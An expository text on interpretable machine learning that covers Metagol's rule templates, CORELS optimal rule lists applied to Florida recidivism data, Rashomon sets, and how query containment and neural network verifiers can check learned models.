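Metagol's invented predicates have no meaningful names, which makes its rules harder to read. It names them by adding a number to the name of the target, as in `ggparent_1`, so a reviewer has to work out from the rules about fathers and mothers that `ggparent_2` means "parent" before the other two make sense. In another experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, Metagol learned a strategy for building a stable wall out of bricks. It invented `buildWall_3`, which holds if the bricks are offset and there are no gaps. They suggest reading this predicate as "stable", which is reasonable, but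 that interpretation comes from the people who ran the experiment. Researchers have since tested how well other people understand invented predicates.

Rules over familiar predicates are easier to check. NELL is a database of facts that a program at Carnegie Mellon University extracted from web pages. Metagol learned from NELL's sports data that an athlete's home stadium is that of the athlete's team. Muggleton and colleagues used this rule to infer six facts missing from the database, then looked them up online and found that four were correct. They could trace the two errors to the database, which listed the Los Angeles Lakers as the only team based at the Staples Center.

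Predicate invention also uses up rules, and Metagol caps their number. By default, the maximum number of rules in a program is log₂ of the number of examples, so the four-rule program above needs at least 16 examples. Users with fewer examples can set the cap themselves. In the wall-building experiment, Metagol was over 90% accurate after one positive and one negative example. Progol stayed at 50%, the same as guessing, because it could learn only a rule that places a single brick. But the task needs recursion, so it was bound to favour Metagol.

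### A relation that the chain template cannot express

Other losses are beyond repair by invention. Suppose the user supplies only the chain template and wants to learn which pairs stand in both of two relations, q and r:

```
both(A,B) :- q(A,B), r(A,B).
```

The known facts are q(a,b), q(c,d) and r(a,b), so `both` should hold for (a,b) but not for (c,d).

A chain rule needs two facts where the second object of one is the first object of the other. Here b and d never come first, so no chain rule can derive anything from these facts. An invented predicate does not help, because it would need a chain rule of its own, which could not derive anything either. So no program built from the chain template, however long, covers the positive example. With the template `P(A,B) :- Q(A,B), R(A,B)` added, one rule solves the problem.

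Muggleton and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which two nodes have an undirected edge if there is an edge in each direction. They prove that, given suitable background predicates, rules with two conditions and two-argument predicates can simulate a universal Turing machine. In principle, then, such rules can compute this relation without a template made for it. But they add that the resulting program would be cumbersome and slow to learn, and they recommend supplying the right template. Their proof covers the whole class of two-condition rules, and a short list of templates can be far less expressive.

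### Reducing a set of templates

A user would like a short list of templates from which Metagol can recover all the others. Cropper and Tourret compare three ways to decide whether a template is redundant. Subsumption reduction removes a template if another template subsumes it, and entailment reduction removes it if the others together entail it. Derivation reduction, which they introduced, removes it only if the learner can build it from the others by replacing a condition in one template with the body of another. This is the same step as replacing `inv` with its definition.

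The first two tests can remove templates that the learner needs. The rule `father(A,B) :- parent(A,B), male(A)` requires the template `P(A,B) :- Q(A,B), R(A)`. If `P(A,B) :- Q(A,B)` is also in the set, both tests delete the longer template because the shorter one subsumes and entails it. The entailment holds because if every parent were a father, every male parent would be too. With only the shorter template, however, the learner can only propose that every parent is a father. Derivation reduction keeps the longer template because the shorter one cannot produce it.

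Cropper and Tourret then ask whether templates with at most two conditions are enough to recover infinite classes of longer templates. For predicates with one argument, the short templates are enough under all three tests. The next table gives the results for predicates with two or more arguments. Each class in the table also has the restrictions of the classes above it.

| Class of templates | Subsumption | Entailment | Derivation |
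|---|---|---|---|
| Connected: the literals do not fall into groups with no variable in common | Yes | Yes | No |
| Datalog: every variable in the head is also in the body | Only up to two arguments | Yes | No |
| Every variable occurs at least twice | No | Yes | No |
| No literal contains the same variable twice | No | Yes | No |

Entailment gives the smallest sets, and in one case it reduced 77,398 templates to two. But derivation is the test that matches what Metagol can build, and there the result is negative. For predicates with up to two arguments, Cropper and Tourret prove that no finite set is enough, even with longer templates. Their counterexample starts from this one:

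```
P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(A,D), S(B,C), T(B,D), U(C,D).
```

If every predicate in the body means "knows", the rule links two people who both know C and D, where C also knows D. To split it into shorter rules, Metagol would need to replace some of the conditions with an invented predicate that has an argument for each person they share with the rest of the rule. If the predicate replaces two or more conditions, they share at least three people with the rest, but a two-argument predicate has room for only two. If it replaces one condition, the rule is as long as before. Cropper and Tourret construct larger versions with 8, 11, 14 and more conditions that cannot be split either, so any finite list of templates misses some of them and cannot let Metagol learn every Datalog program.

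Predicates with three arguments could include the third person, but Cropper and Tourret give a rule with eleven conditions that cannot be split even with such predicates. They leave open whether some finite set of longer templates is enough for predicates with three or more arguments.

### Results with reduced sets

Cropper and Tourret ran Metagol with each kind of reduced set in three domains, allowing ten minutes per task. The first domain had eight artificial tasks in which Metagol had to learn to tell eastbound from westbound trains by their carriages. In the second, it had to learn text transformations, such as turning "Arthur Joe Juan" into "AJJ", from five examples each. In the third, it had to learn the rules of eight simple games from records of play. Cropper and Tourret also tried a "short derivation" set, which leaves out the templates with more than two conditions.

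| | Subsumption | Entailment | Derivation | Short derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains: accuracy | 80% | 73% | 88% | 100% |
| Trains: time | 292 s | 342 s | 174 s | 25 s |
| Text: accuracy | 22% | 22% | 32% | 56% |
| Text: time | 467 s | 467 s | 407 s | 270 s |
| Games: balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% | 72% | 73% |
| Games: time | 316 s | 316 s | 327 s | 296 s |

The short derivation set did best throughout, although it can express less than the full derivation set. For the train tasks, it has nine templates instead of twelve, which shrinks the space of three-rule programs from about 10²⁴ to about 10¹⁴. Cropper and Tourret saw no train task that needed the three missing templates, which is unsurprising because the tasks only relate a train to its carriages and their loads.

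Many of the low scores come from running out of time. On the sixth train task, Metagol with the entailment-reduced set used the full 600 seconds in every run and scored 50%, the same score it would get by rejecting every train. On the games, the short set was faster than the full derivation set, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The choice of templates also affected how the learned programs read. In the hardest train task, the target was a train with one long two-wheeled carriage and another long carriage with three wheels. With the entailment-reduced set, Metagol learned a program of three rules. The first accepts a train A if it has a carriage B for which the invented predicate `f1(A,B)` holds. The second makes `f1(A,B)` true if B has three wheels and a further invented predicate, `f2`, holds for the train. The third defines that predicate:

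```
f2(A) :- has_car(A,B), has_car(A,B).
```

The predicate `f2` means only that the train has a carriage, which the first rule already requires. Its condition appears twice because the template has two places to fill. The program is wrong because it accepts any train with a three-wheeled carriage, but to see this a reader has to work out that `f2` adds no condition. With the short derivation set, Metagol learned a correct program. After replacing its invented predicates with their definitions, Cropper and Tourret got a single rule. It was one literal shorter than the target because three-wheeled carriages are always long.

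### Who supplies the templates

Andrew Cropper helped write Metagol and later became one of the main critics of its templates. In *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, Cropper and Morel (2021) call the need for user-supplied templates the major limitation of Metagol and its relatives, including systems that fill in templates by gradient descent. These learners find no solution if the templates are insufficient, and Cropper and Morel cite the theorem on irreducible templates to argue that in some cases no user could supply enough. Their system, POPPI, adds predicate invention to Popper. The user declares which predicates a rule may contain and sets size limits, and POPPI infers the number and types of an invented predicate's arguments.

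POPPI replaces templates with numeric limits on program size. In their experiments, Cropper and Morel allowed six variables and five conditions per rule, and three rules per program. The rule about two shared acquaintances fits within these limits, but the related rule with eight conditions does not. A user can raise the limits, however, which takes less expertise than guessing the shape of an unknown rule. POPPI can also take templates as extra constraints, and ILASP's *Metarules* page explains how to simulate them in ILASP.

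In 2015, Muggleton and colleagues defended templates by arguing that they are logical statements, so a program can reason about them and find redundant ones, which it cannot do with mode declarations. Patsantzis and Muggleton (2021), in *Meta-Interpretive Learning as Metarule Specialisation*, go further and have the learner produce the templates. They concede the common criticism that users have no principled way to choose templates. They list fourteen standard templates with two-argument predicates and at most two conditions. Supplying all fourteen would spare the user the choice but greatly enlarge the search space. For programs of three rules built from ten predicate names, going from three templates to fourteen multiplies the bound on the number of programs by about a hundred.

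Patsantzis and Muggleton's program TOIL, part of a learner called Louise, starts from very general templates such as `P(A,B) :- Q(C,D), R(E,F)`, in which all the variables differ. It uses the examples and background knowledge to work out which variables have to be the same, and the chain template is one possible result. When Patsantzis and Muggleton gradually replaced Louise's hand-written templates with learned ones, accuracy held steady and training took slightly longer. They say that the irreducibility result does not apply to their method, since it specialises general templates and does not have to build long ones out of short ones. In TOIL's most general form, the user still has to set a maximum number of literals, much as with POPPI, but nothing else.

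Patsantzis and Muggleton also object to the word "template". In their view, metarules are background knowledge that takes part in the proof, whereas other systems merely fill in blanks. *Self-Supervised Inductive Logic Programming* (2025) describes metarules in the same way. The distinction matters for how the learner works but does not change what a given set of metarules can express, because every rule learned is still an instance of some metarule.

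More recent work mostly automates the choice of templates. *Pre-Training Meta-Rule Selection Policy for Visual Generative Abductive Learning* (2025) trains a model to select templates for tasks that combine images and logic, and describes finding a suitable set as an unsolved problem. In *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025), a language model that also processes images proposes rules, and a fixed procedure turns them into templates by replacing predicate names and constants with variables. Metagol then builds every rule in the final program from a template that a reviewer can look up, so the language model cannot introduce an undeclared form, as the one in Benterki and colleagues' system can. But if the language model proposes no rule that yields a template the solution needs, Metagol cannot find the solution unless other templates can be combined to replace the missing one.

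*Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (2026) leaves the choice of templates to the user and argues that this is a small burden, because templates are usually general enough to reuse across domains and the system can make up for a missing one by combining others through predicate invention. Combining templates works for the great-grandparent rule, but the paper's two sample templates, the chain and `P(X,Y) :- Q(X,Y), R(Y)`, could not express `both` in the example with q and r. The chain still has no linked facts to match there, and the example lacks the one-argument predicate that the second template needs.

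## How CORELS finds short rule lists with a proof of optimality

Metagol's rules can refer to themselves and to invented predicates. Many practical tasks need neither, because each case is one row of a table and the program only has to predict a yes or a no from the other columns. For such data, *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), a system that gives up recursion and relations between objects to get a stronger guarantee. It returns a list of rules with a proof that no other list in its space is better.

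### Rule lists and their cost

A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules that ends in a default. CORELS learned this one from court records in Florida, to predict whether a person will face a new criminal charge within two years:

```
if age is 18-20 and sex is male then predict yes
else if age is 21-22 and priors are 2-3 then predict yes
else if priors are more than 3 then predict yes
else predict no
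```

"Priors" are earlier offences. The first rule whose condition holds decides the case, so a reader generally has to remember which earlier conditions failed. Here all three rules predict yes, so their order doesn't matter.

The user prepares the conditions before the search begins. For the Florida data, Angelino and colleagues turned six attributes into 13 yes-or-no features, which a program combined into about 122 conditions, each made of one feature or two joined by "and". A candidate list puts some of these conditions in order. Each rule predicts the more common outcome among the training cases it decides, so CORELS does not have to search over the predictions. Even so, there are about 25 billion possible lists of up to five rules.

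CORELS looks for the list with the lowest cost:

cost = error rate on the training data + λ × number of rules

The user sets λ. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to lower the error rate by more than one percentage point to be worth adding. Progol's score also penalises length, but it counts conditions, whereas CORELS counts rules, so a rule with two features adds the same penalty as a rule with one.

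### The search and its bounds

CORELS uses branch and bound, a standard method for searching large spaces without visiting every member. It starts with the empty list and extends it one rule at a time. For each unfinished list, it adds the errors its rules have made to the penalty for those rules. No extension can have a lower total, because later rules cannot change cases that earlier rules have decided, and every new rule adds to the penalty. If this sum is at least as high as the total for the best list found so far, CORELS discards the unfinished list and all its extensions.

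Suppose that the penalty λ is 0.01 per rule and the best list so far has an objective value of 0.35. If an unfinished list of two rules has already misclassified 34% of the training cases, every list that begins with those two rules has an objective value of at least 0.34 + 0.02 = 0.36. CORELS can therefore discard all of these lists without evaluating them.

The same reasoning limits the length of the list. When there are two possible outcomes, the empty list predicts the more common one for everybody, so it is wrong in at most half the cases and costs at most 1/2. A list of K rules costs at least λK, even if it makes no errors. An optimal list cannot cost more than the empty list, so λK is at most 1/2, and

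K ≤ 1/(2λ).

At λ = 0.01, no optimal list has more than 50 rules. Once CORELS has found a list with an objective value of 0.35, the limit drops to 35. This limit follows from the objective and never excludes an optimal list, unlike the size limits that ILP users set by hand. The user still has to decide how much accuracy a rule is worth.

Three other bounds make the search practical:

- **Useful rules.** Every rule in an optimal list must correctly classify at least a fraction λ of the training cases. Otherwise, deleting it would save more in penalty than it could add in errors. It also follows that the user can leave out rare conditions from the start without losing the optimum.
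- **Reordered rules.** Two unfinished lists with the same conditions in a different order decide the same cases. CORELS keeps only the order with the lower bound.
- **Unavoidable errors.** If ten people match on every condition and four of them reoffended, any list will misclassify at least four of the ten. CORELS adds such errors to the lower bound for all cases that are still undecided.

On the Florida data, CORELS found the best list in about a second and needed about a minute to prove that it was the best. Without the bound on unavoidable errors, it ran out of memory after two hours, at about 250 gigabytes, before finishing. On data about police stops in New York, the bound on reordered rules mattered most, and removing it lengthened the run from about a minute to more than an hour.

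The proof gets harder as λ gets smaller, because longer lists become worthwhile. For the New York data, the average run took 0.6 seconds at λ = 0.04, where the best lists had two rules, and about 27 minutes at λ = 0.0025, where they had six to ten.

### What the certificate covers

The proof of optimality shows that no rule list has a lower objective value for one set of training cases, one set of conditions and one value of λ. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) points out that the order of the search affects its speed but not the lowest objective value it reaches, given enough time and memory. In Progol, by contrast, the order of the examples could change the objective value of the result.

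The guarantee helps a user find out why a model is poor. CART, a decision-tree learner from 1984, chooses one split at a time without revising earlier ones. If a CART tree is inaccurate, CART may have missed a better tree of the same size. If the best list from CORELS is inaccurate, the search is not the cause, and the user has to change the conditions, λ or the type of model.

However, the certificate does not cover rule lists that use conditions outside the prepared set. In the Florida experiment, that set had no conditions that combined three features or used "not". The set also depends on how someone has divided numbers into ranges. The original data divided ages at 25 and 45. Angelino and colleagues used finer ranges for young people (18–20, 21–22 and 23–25), so no list could separate 23-year-olds from 24-year-olds. Another list in their paper uses the range 21–23, which these features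 cannot express.

The certificate also covers only the training data. A list with the lowest objective value on those cases may do worse than another list on new data, and only a test on unseen cases can show whether it does. Angelino and colleagues also warn that their lists predict outcomes without identifying causes, so nobody should base policy on them as if they were causal.

### The recidivism experiment

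American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula, to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores and claimed that they were biased against black defendants. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that such a model can reproduce scores without using the same features as the tool. ProPublica's model used race, but COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. According to *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020), later research did not validate ProPublica's findings, but the dispute showed how hard it is to check a secret score.

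Angelino and colleagues asked whether a transparent model could do as well as COMPAS. They used ProPublica's records of people who received a COMPAS score before trial in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. After removing incomplete records, they had 6,907 people, of whom 46% faced a new charge within two years. They divided the data into ten parts and tested CORELS on each part after training it on the other nine. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and they counted 5 or more as a prediction that the person would face a new charge within two years.

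With λ = 0.005, CORELS had a mean test accuracy of 66.5%, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. The standard deviation across the ten tests was almost two points for each, so the half-point difference means little. Eight other learners, including logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees, did about as well, with no statistically significant differences between them.

The list printed above is typical of seven of the ten runs. In the other three, CORELS added a rule that predicts yes for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three priors. Angelino and colleagues also ran CORELS with only age and priors as features, and it found the same list in all ten runs:

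```
if priors are more than 3 then predict yes
else if age is under 25 and priors are 2-3 then predict yes
else predict no
```

This list was again about as accurate as COMPAS. COMPAS requires more than 130 answers about each person, and Rudin notes that typing errors seem to be common. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of questionnaires would contain at least one error.

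The rule lists did not remove the racial disparity. Like COMPAS, they wrongly predicted yes more often for black defendants and wrongly predicted no more often for white defendants. When Angelino and colleagues added race to the features, no optimal list used it. They suggest that age and criminal history explain the disparity, since black defendants in the data were younger and had an average of 4.4 earlier crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Anyone who considers the disparity unfair can still identify the rule responsible for it.

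The experiment is good evidence that COMPAS's secrecy and 130 questions did not make it more accurate on these data. But matching COMPAS is a weak test, since a program that predicted no for everyone would be right 54% of the time. Reducing COMPAS's ten-point score to yes or no also discards some of its information, and CORELS had the advantage of training on people from the same county and years as the test cases. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) also cautions that the outcome data may not include crimes outside Broward County.

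### Does a short model cost accuracy?

Cynthia Rudin, who co-developed CORELS, thinks the Florida result is typical. In her 2018 paper, she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of priors, where she says simple models often do about as well as neural networks and boosted trees. She adds that a readable model can raise accuracy by helping people find mistakes in the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but correcting the data after reading the models led to significant improvements.

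Learning theory gives a reason to doubt that this holds everywhere. An interpretability constraint can never improve the best possible fit to the training data, though it can raise or lower accuracy on new data. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) describes cases where the constraint lowers accuracy, makes no difference or improves it, and says it can also slow learning. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) places the trade-off in cases where no interpretable model is among the accurate ones. How often this happens is an empirical question.

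The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that accuracy generally requires complex models, and he gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Rudin (2025) replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman was grading CART, his own algorithm, and not decision trees in general. Computers can now find far better trees of the same size. Angelino and colleagues estimate that a CORELS search that takes 36 seconds on a modern laptop would have taken 13.5 days on 1984 hardware.

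Rudin also argues that noise makes simple models competitive. If the outcome is partly random, complex models fit the noise and do worse on new cases, so the analyst has to choose from a simpler class. Many models in that class perform about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple, since simple functions can often approximate more complex ones. She accepts that the argument may fail where there is little noise. For example, a picture of a chair always shows a chair, and complex neural networks dominate in vision and language.

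The weak point for rule lists is the assumption that simple functions approximate complex ones well enough. A dataset may have thousands of good models, none of which is a list of three rules. Rudin counts a fairly broad range of models as simple, including optimised trees and generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each variable. She says that many noisy problems need a more complex model than a linear one.

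Recent comparisons are mixed:

- *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a study by Johansson and colleagues of 16 classification tasks from drug research. Opaque ensembles were more accurate than decision trees and decision lists, but the penalty for using an interpretable model was limited.
- In *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network designed to be interpretable beat standard interpretable models on nearly all datasets. It matched XGBoost, a widely used learner of boosted trees, on two datasets and fell slightly below it on three.
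- *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports 82.88% accuracy on 55 datasets for a model whose predictions are weighted averages of training labels. This is within 0.2% of TabICL, the opaque model it builds on.
- Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. On the 79 classification datasets, no method was consistently best.

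These results support Rudin's claim if "interpretable" covers a wide range of models, but the evidence for short rules is weaker. The neural network in *XNNTab* did better than the standard readable models, and the model that nearly equalled TabICL gives readers weights on past cases instead of rules. Billa and colleagues included optimal sparse trees but no opaque models, so their benchmark cannot measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring interpretability. Their results do suggest that someone who needs a readable classifier should try several kinds. Methods that optimise for sparsity took much longer to train.

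### The other good models

Rudin's argument relies on what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model in the chosen space whose objective value is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest, where the user chooses ε. If the best rule list has an objective value of 0.35 and ε is 0.05, the set contains every list with a value up to 0.3675.

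A program can find the whole set by branch and bound if it discards an unfinished model only when every extension would exceed this higher limit. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS in this way, and *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) does the equivalent for small trees. With only 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees of depth four. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists the trees in order of increasing objective value, so a user can stop once they have enough.

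Like CORELS, these programs all needed someone to cut numbers into ranges first. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) removed this step for trees. Its program can consider every possible cut-point because neighbouring cut-points give similar results. Suppose a tree's score is its number of errors plus a penalty for size, the limit is 75, and the best tree that splits at a certain age scores 85. If moving the split to another age sends only eight people to the other side, the score can fall by at most eight, to 77, so the program can skip that age too.

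The program finds the complete set when it uses exact calculations. An approximate version ran a median of 270 times faster and still recovered nearly all the trees. Heile and colleagues found that coarse ranges can hide many good trees and the features that matter in them. The ranges can also hide disagreement between good models about individual people.

The two Florida lists show how much such disagreement can matter to a defendant:

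| Person | List with age, sex and priors | List with age and priors |
|---|---|---|
| Man of 19 with no priors | Yes | No |
| Woman of 19 with three priors | No | Yes |

Both lists are about as accurate as COMPAS, and each is optimal for its own set of conditions, yet they give opposite predictions for both people. (Angelino and colleagues did not compute a Rashomon set, so these are only two examples of good models.)

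An auditor who sees only the first list can still establish exactly what it does, because the list is the whole model. For instance, the auditor can see that it treats young men more harshly than young women with the same record. But the auditor cannot tell from the list whether sex was needed for its accuracy, and the second list suggests that it was not. The optimal lists also leave out race, but this does not prove that every list with nearly the same objective value does so.

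With the full Rashomon set, an auditor could look for an equally good model without the objectionable feature, or count how many of the good models predict yes for a particular person. Rudin and colleagues recommend giving domain experts many interpretable models, partly because the experts' reasons for choosing one help define what interpretability means for that problem. However, if the program that produced the set used only a few cut-points, all the models in the set may give a person the same prediction when other good models, with different cut-points, give a different one.

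## What a computer can check in a rule set

An auditor can check a three-rule list by reading it. Reading is less reliable when a program has dozens of rules or its rules relate several objects, and running the program on examples misses the cases nobody thought to try. For some rule sets, though, a computer can determine whether a claim holds for every possible input, such as that everyone the rules accept has a required property, or that two rule sets always agree.

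A database query retrieves all the objects that meet certain conditions, so a non-recursive rule is a query written in logic. One query is contained in another if every answer to the first is also an answer to the second, whatever facts the database holds. Database researchers study this relation as query containment. To check a required property, an auditor writes the property as a query and tests whether the learned rule is contained in it. Two rule sets always agree if each is contained in the other.

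### One check by hand

Suppose a learner has produced this rule for a benefit:

```
eligible(X) :- parent(X,Y), employed(Y), employed(X).
```

It accepts X if X has a child Y and both have jobs. The auditor wants to know whether everyone it accepts has a job:

```
required(X) :- employed(X).
```

The test replaces each variable in the learned rule with a new constant, say X with ann and Y with bob. The body then becomes a database of three facts: ann is a parent of bob, bob is employed, and ann is employed. The rule makes ann eligible in this database, so the test checks whether `required(ann)` also holds there. It does, because ann is employed.

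Checking this one small database is enough, because any database in which the rule accepts a person must contain three matching facts, with that person in ann's place and a child in bob's. Whatever made the property true of ann is therefore also true of that person.

Now suppose the policy requires an eligible person to have an employed parent:

```
required(X) :- parent(Z,X), employed(Z).
```

The test fails because no fact in the small database lists ann as somebody's child. The three facts are a counterexample in which the rule accepts ann but the policy does not.

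In ILP terms, the test asks whether the property subsumes the learned rule once both heads have the same name. It can also find redundant conditions. The faulty train program that Metagol learned in Cropper and Tourret's experiment used an invented predicate, `f2`, that added nothing. With its invented predicates replaced by their definitions, the program is a single rule:

```
f(A) :- has_car(A,B), three_wheels(B), has_car(A,C).
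```

Deleting the last condition gives a rule contained in this one, since C can be the same carriage as B. This rule is also contained in the shorter one, so both accept the same trains. The target required every accepted train to have a two-wheeled carriage. A test of this rule for that property fails and returns a counterexample, a train with a single three-wheeled carriage.

### How the difficulty depends on the bound

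Chandra and Merlin showed in 1977 that containment between single non-recursive rules without function symbols is NP-complete, as subsumption is. Limiting the size of the rules keeps the test short. If the learned rule has m conditions and the property has k, there are at most mᵏ ways to match the property's conditions to those of the learned rule. With five conditions in each, a computer can try all 3,125 combinations almost instantly.

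For a set of non-recursive rules, the program repeats the test for each rule. Invented predicates can make the set much larger than it looks. For example, a Metagol-style program might define "parent" as father or mother, define "grandparent" as "parent" applied twice, and then double the distance four more times. Its seven rules reach back 32 generations, but become 2³², or about 4.3 billion, rules when written out in terms of fathers and mothers. Predicates that shorten a program for its reader can therefore make it take far longer to check.

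If the learned program is recursive, it expands into infinitely many rules, so there are infinitely many small databases to try and the checker needs another method. If only the property is recursive, the test still works, because a Datalog program always finishes on a finite set of facts. *Query Containment for Highly Expressive Datalog Fragments* (Bourhis, Krötzsch and Rudolph, 2014) surveys known results on recursive learned programs and adds new ones. In a linear program, each body contains at most one predicate that the program defines. In a monadic program, the defined predicates have one argument. In a guarded program, each rule has a condition on a stored relation, and that condition contains all the variables of the head.

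| Learned program | Property or second program | Deciding containment |
|---|---|---|
| One non-recursive rule | One non-recursive rule | NP-complete |
| Linear and monadic | Set of single-step rules | Polynomial memory |
| Linear | Set of single-step rules | Exponential memory |
| Any Datalog program | Set of single-step rules | Doubly exponential time |
| Any Datalog program | Non-recursive program with intermediate predicates | Triply exponential time |
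| Monadic | Monadic | Doubly exponential time |
| Guarded | Guarded | Doubly exponential time |
| Any Datalog program | Any Datalog program | Undecidable |

(Single-step rules use only stored relations in their bodies. Doubly exponential means 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, or worse, for an input of size n.)

Metagol's tail recursion template produces linear rules, such as the definition of "ancestor" as a parent of an ancestor. Simple rule shapes don't help much once recursion can branch. *First Order-Rewritability and Containment of Conjunctive Queries in Horn Description Logics* (2020) proves that checking a monadic program against a single non-recursive rule can take doubly exponential time, even if stored relations have at most two arguments and rule bodies are tree-shaped.

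The last row of the table is Shmueli's result that no procedure can decide containment between arbitrary Datalog programs. If containment fails, a computer can find a counterexample by expanding the learned rules step by step, turning each expansion into a small database and running the other program on it. If containment holds, this search never ends. An auditor can stop after, say, ten recursive steps, but then knows only that there is no counterexample up to that depth.

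Negation also makes checking harder. Containment is undecidable for the database language SQL, which lets a query use "not" freely. *Queries with Guarded Negation (full version)* (2012) shows that it is decidable, in doubly exponential time, for versions of SQL and Datalog that restrict negation with a guard. CORELS lists contain negation too, since "else" means that the earlier conditions failed. But each list applies to a single row of a table, and the 13 yes-or-no features in the Florida data allow at most 2¹³ = 8,192 different rows, so a program can try them all.

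### The same questions for neural networks

Many neural networks consist of units called ReLUs, which add up weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. When it is known which units are on (positive) and which are off, the network computes a linear function that standard methods can check quickly, but n units can be on or off in 2ⁿ combinations.

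One example is a network with two hidden units that computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which always equals the input x. A checker can prove this by considering two cases. If x is positive, only the first unit is on and the output is x. If x is negative, only the second unit is on and the output is −(−x), which is also x.

Katz and colleagues wanted to verify 45 prototype networks for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so checking every combination of on and off units would take about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases per network. Their program, Reluplex, considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when it has to, and in practice it could ignore many units. It proved, for instance, that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away.

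Rule containment and ReLU verification are both NP-complete, but NP-completeness only describes how checking time can grow in the worst case, so a particular model may be easy or hard to check. A rule with five conditions takes an instant to check, and a network with three units is easy to check by hand, but a network of 300 units needed a new algorithm.

The two problems also differ in which answer is easy to confirm. If a rule passes the containment test, the program can print the match it found, and a person can check it line by line. If a network fails a test, anyone can confirm the failure by running the network on the counterexample, but a claim that no counterexample exists may rest on a very long calculation.

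Neural network verifiers make mistakes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) compared seven tools. On the main benchmarks, the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to 1,082 others. Three of the tools together gave 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. When the organisers also accepted counterexamples that missed the target by up to a millionth, the number of such answers rose to 495. Of these, 437 came from SobolBox, which relies on sampling and does not guarantee its proofs. Some counterexamples worked on one computer and failed on another because of rounding. Containment tests on rules compare symbols, so rounding doesn't affect them.

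Kaulen and colleagues name requiring verifiers to supply proofs as a long-term goal. The case for this has since become stronger. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the runner-up was a verifier its developers created in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest is an image classifier that was also used in 2025. Its properties cover only small changes to particular images, in some cases to a single pixel. The aircraft networks have only 13,000 parameters, but their properties cover large regions of the input space. Architecture also matters. The two vision transformers in one benchmark have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because the team that proposed them cut the number of layers and attention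 heads to make verification feasible.

Asking whether two networks always agree has been harder, because until 2026 the competition's standard format could not directly express a property involving more than one network. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version, released that year, can express such properties directly.

### Explaining single predictions

An auditor may also want to know why a model made a particular prediction. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard such questions are to answer for three kinds of model with yes-or-no features. One is the perceptron, which adds up weighted features and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. Another is the multilayer network, made here of ReLUs.

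| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features reverse the prediction? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Are these features enough to fix the prediction? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Do some k features fix the prediction? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these features get a yes? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

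(Researchers believe that the problems marked "complete" have no polynomial-time solution. CoNP is the counterpart of NP for proving that no counterexample exists, Σ₂ᵖ is believed to be harder than NP, and #P covers counting problems.)

In the first Florida list, for example, having more than three priors guarantees a prediction of yes, whatever the person's age and sex. To check such a claim on a decision tree, a program discards the branches that contradict the known features and checks whether all the remaining leaves agree. Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction is hard even for trees, but it is easy for a perceptron because the program can take the features that push the total furthest towards the prediction.

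Multilayer networks are never easier to analyze than trees or perceptrons, which supports the common view that they are less interpretable. Whether trees or perceptrons are easier depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues also show that finding the smallest change to an input that reverses a prediction is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, given a standard kind of complexity assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights.

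They note that their analysis covers only the worst case and do not claim that it measures human understanding. A tree with a million leaves would still count as easy in the table, though nobody could read it.

### What the checks take for granted

A containment test treats predicates as names. In the benefit example, the rule passed because `employed` occurs in both the rule and the property. Suppose the background knowledge defines it like this:

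```
employed(X) :- on_payroll(X).
```

If an employer also pays pensions through its payroll, the rule accepts retired people, and the test still passes. An auditor who suspects the definition can replace `employed` with `on_payroll` in the rule and test for a current contract instead, and that test fails. But the auditor has to think of checking contracts, and expanding definitions only leads back to the stored facts. Metagol's two wrong answers about athletes' stadiums came from an error in its stored facts, which no test of the rule would have found.

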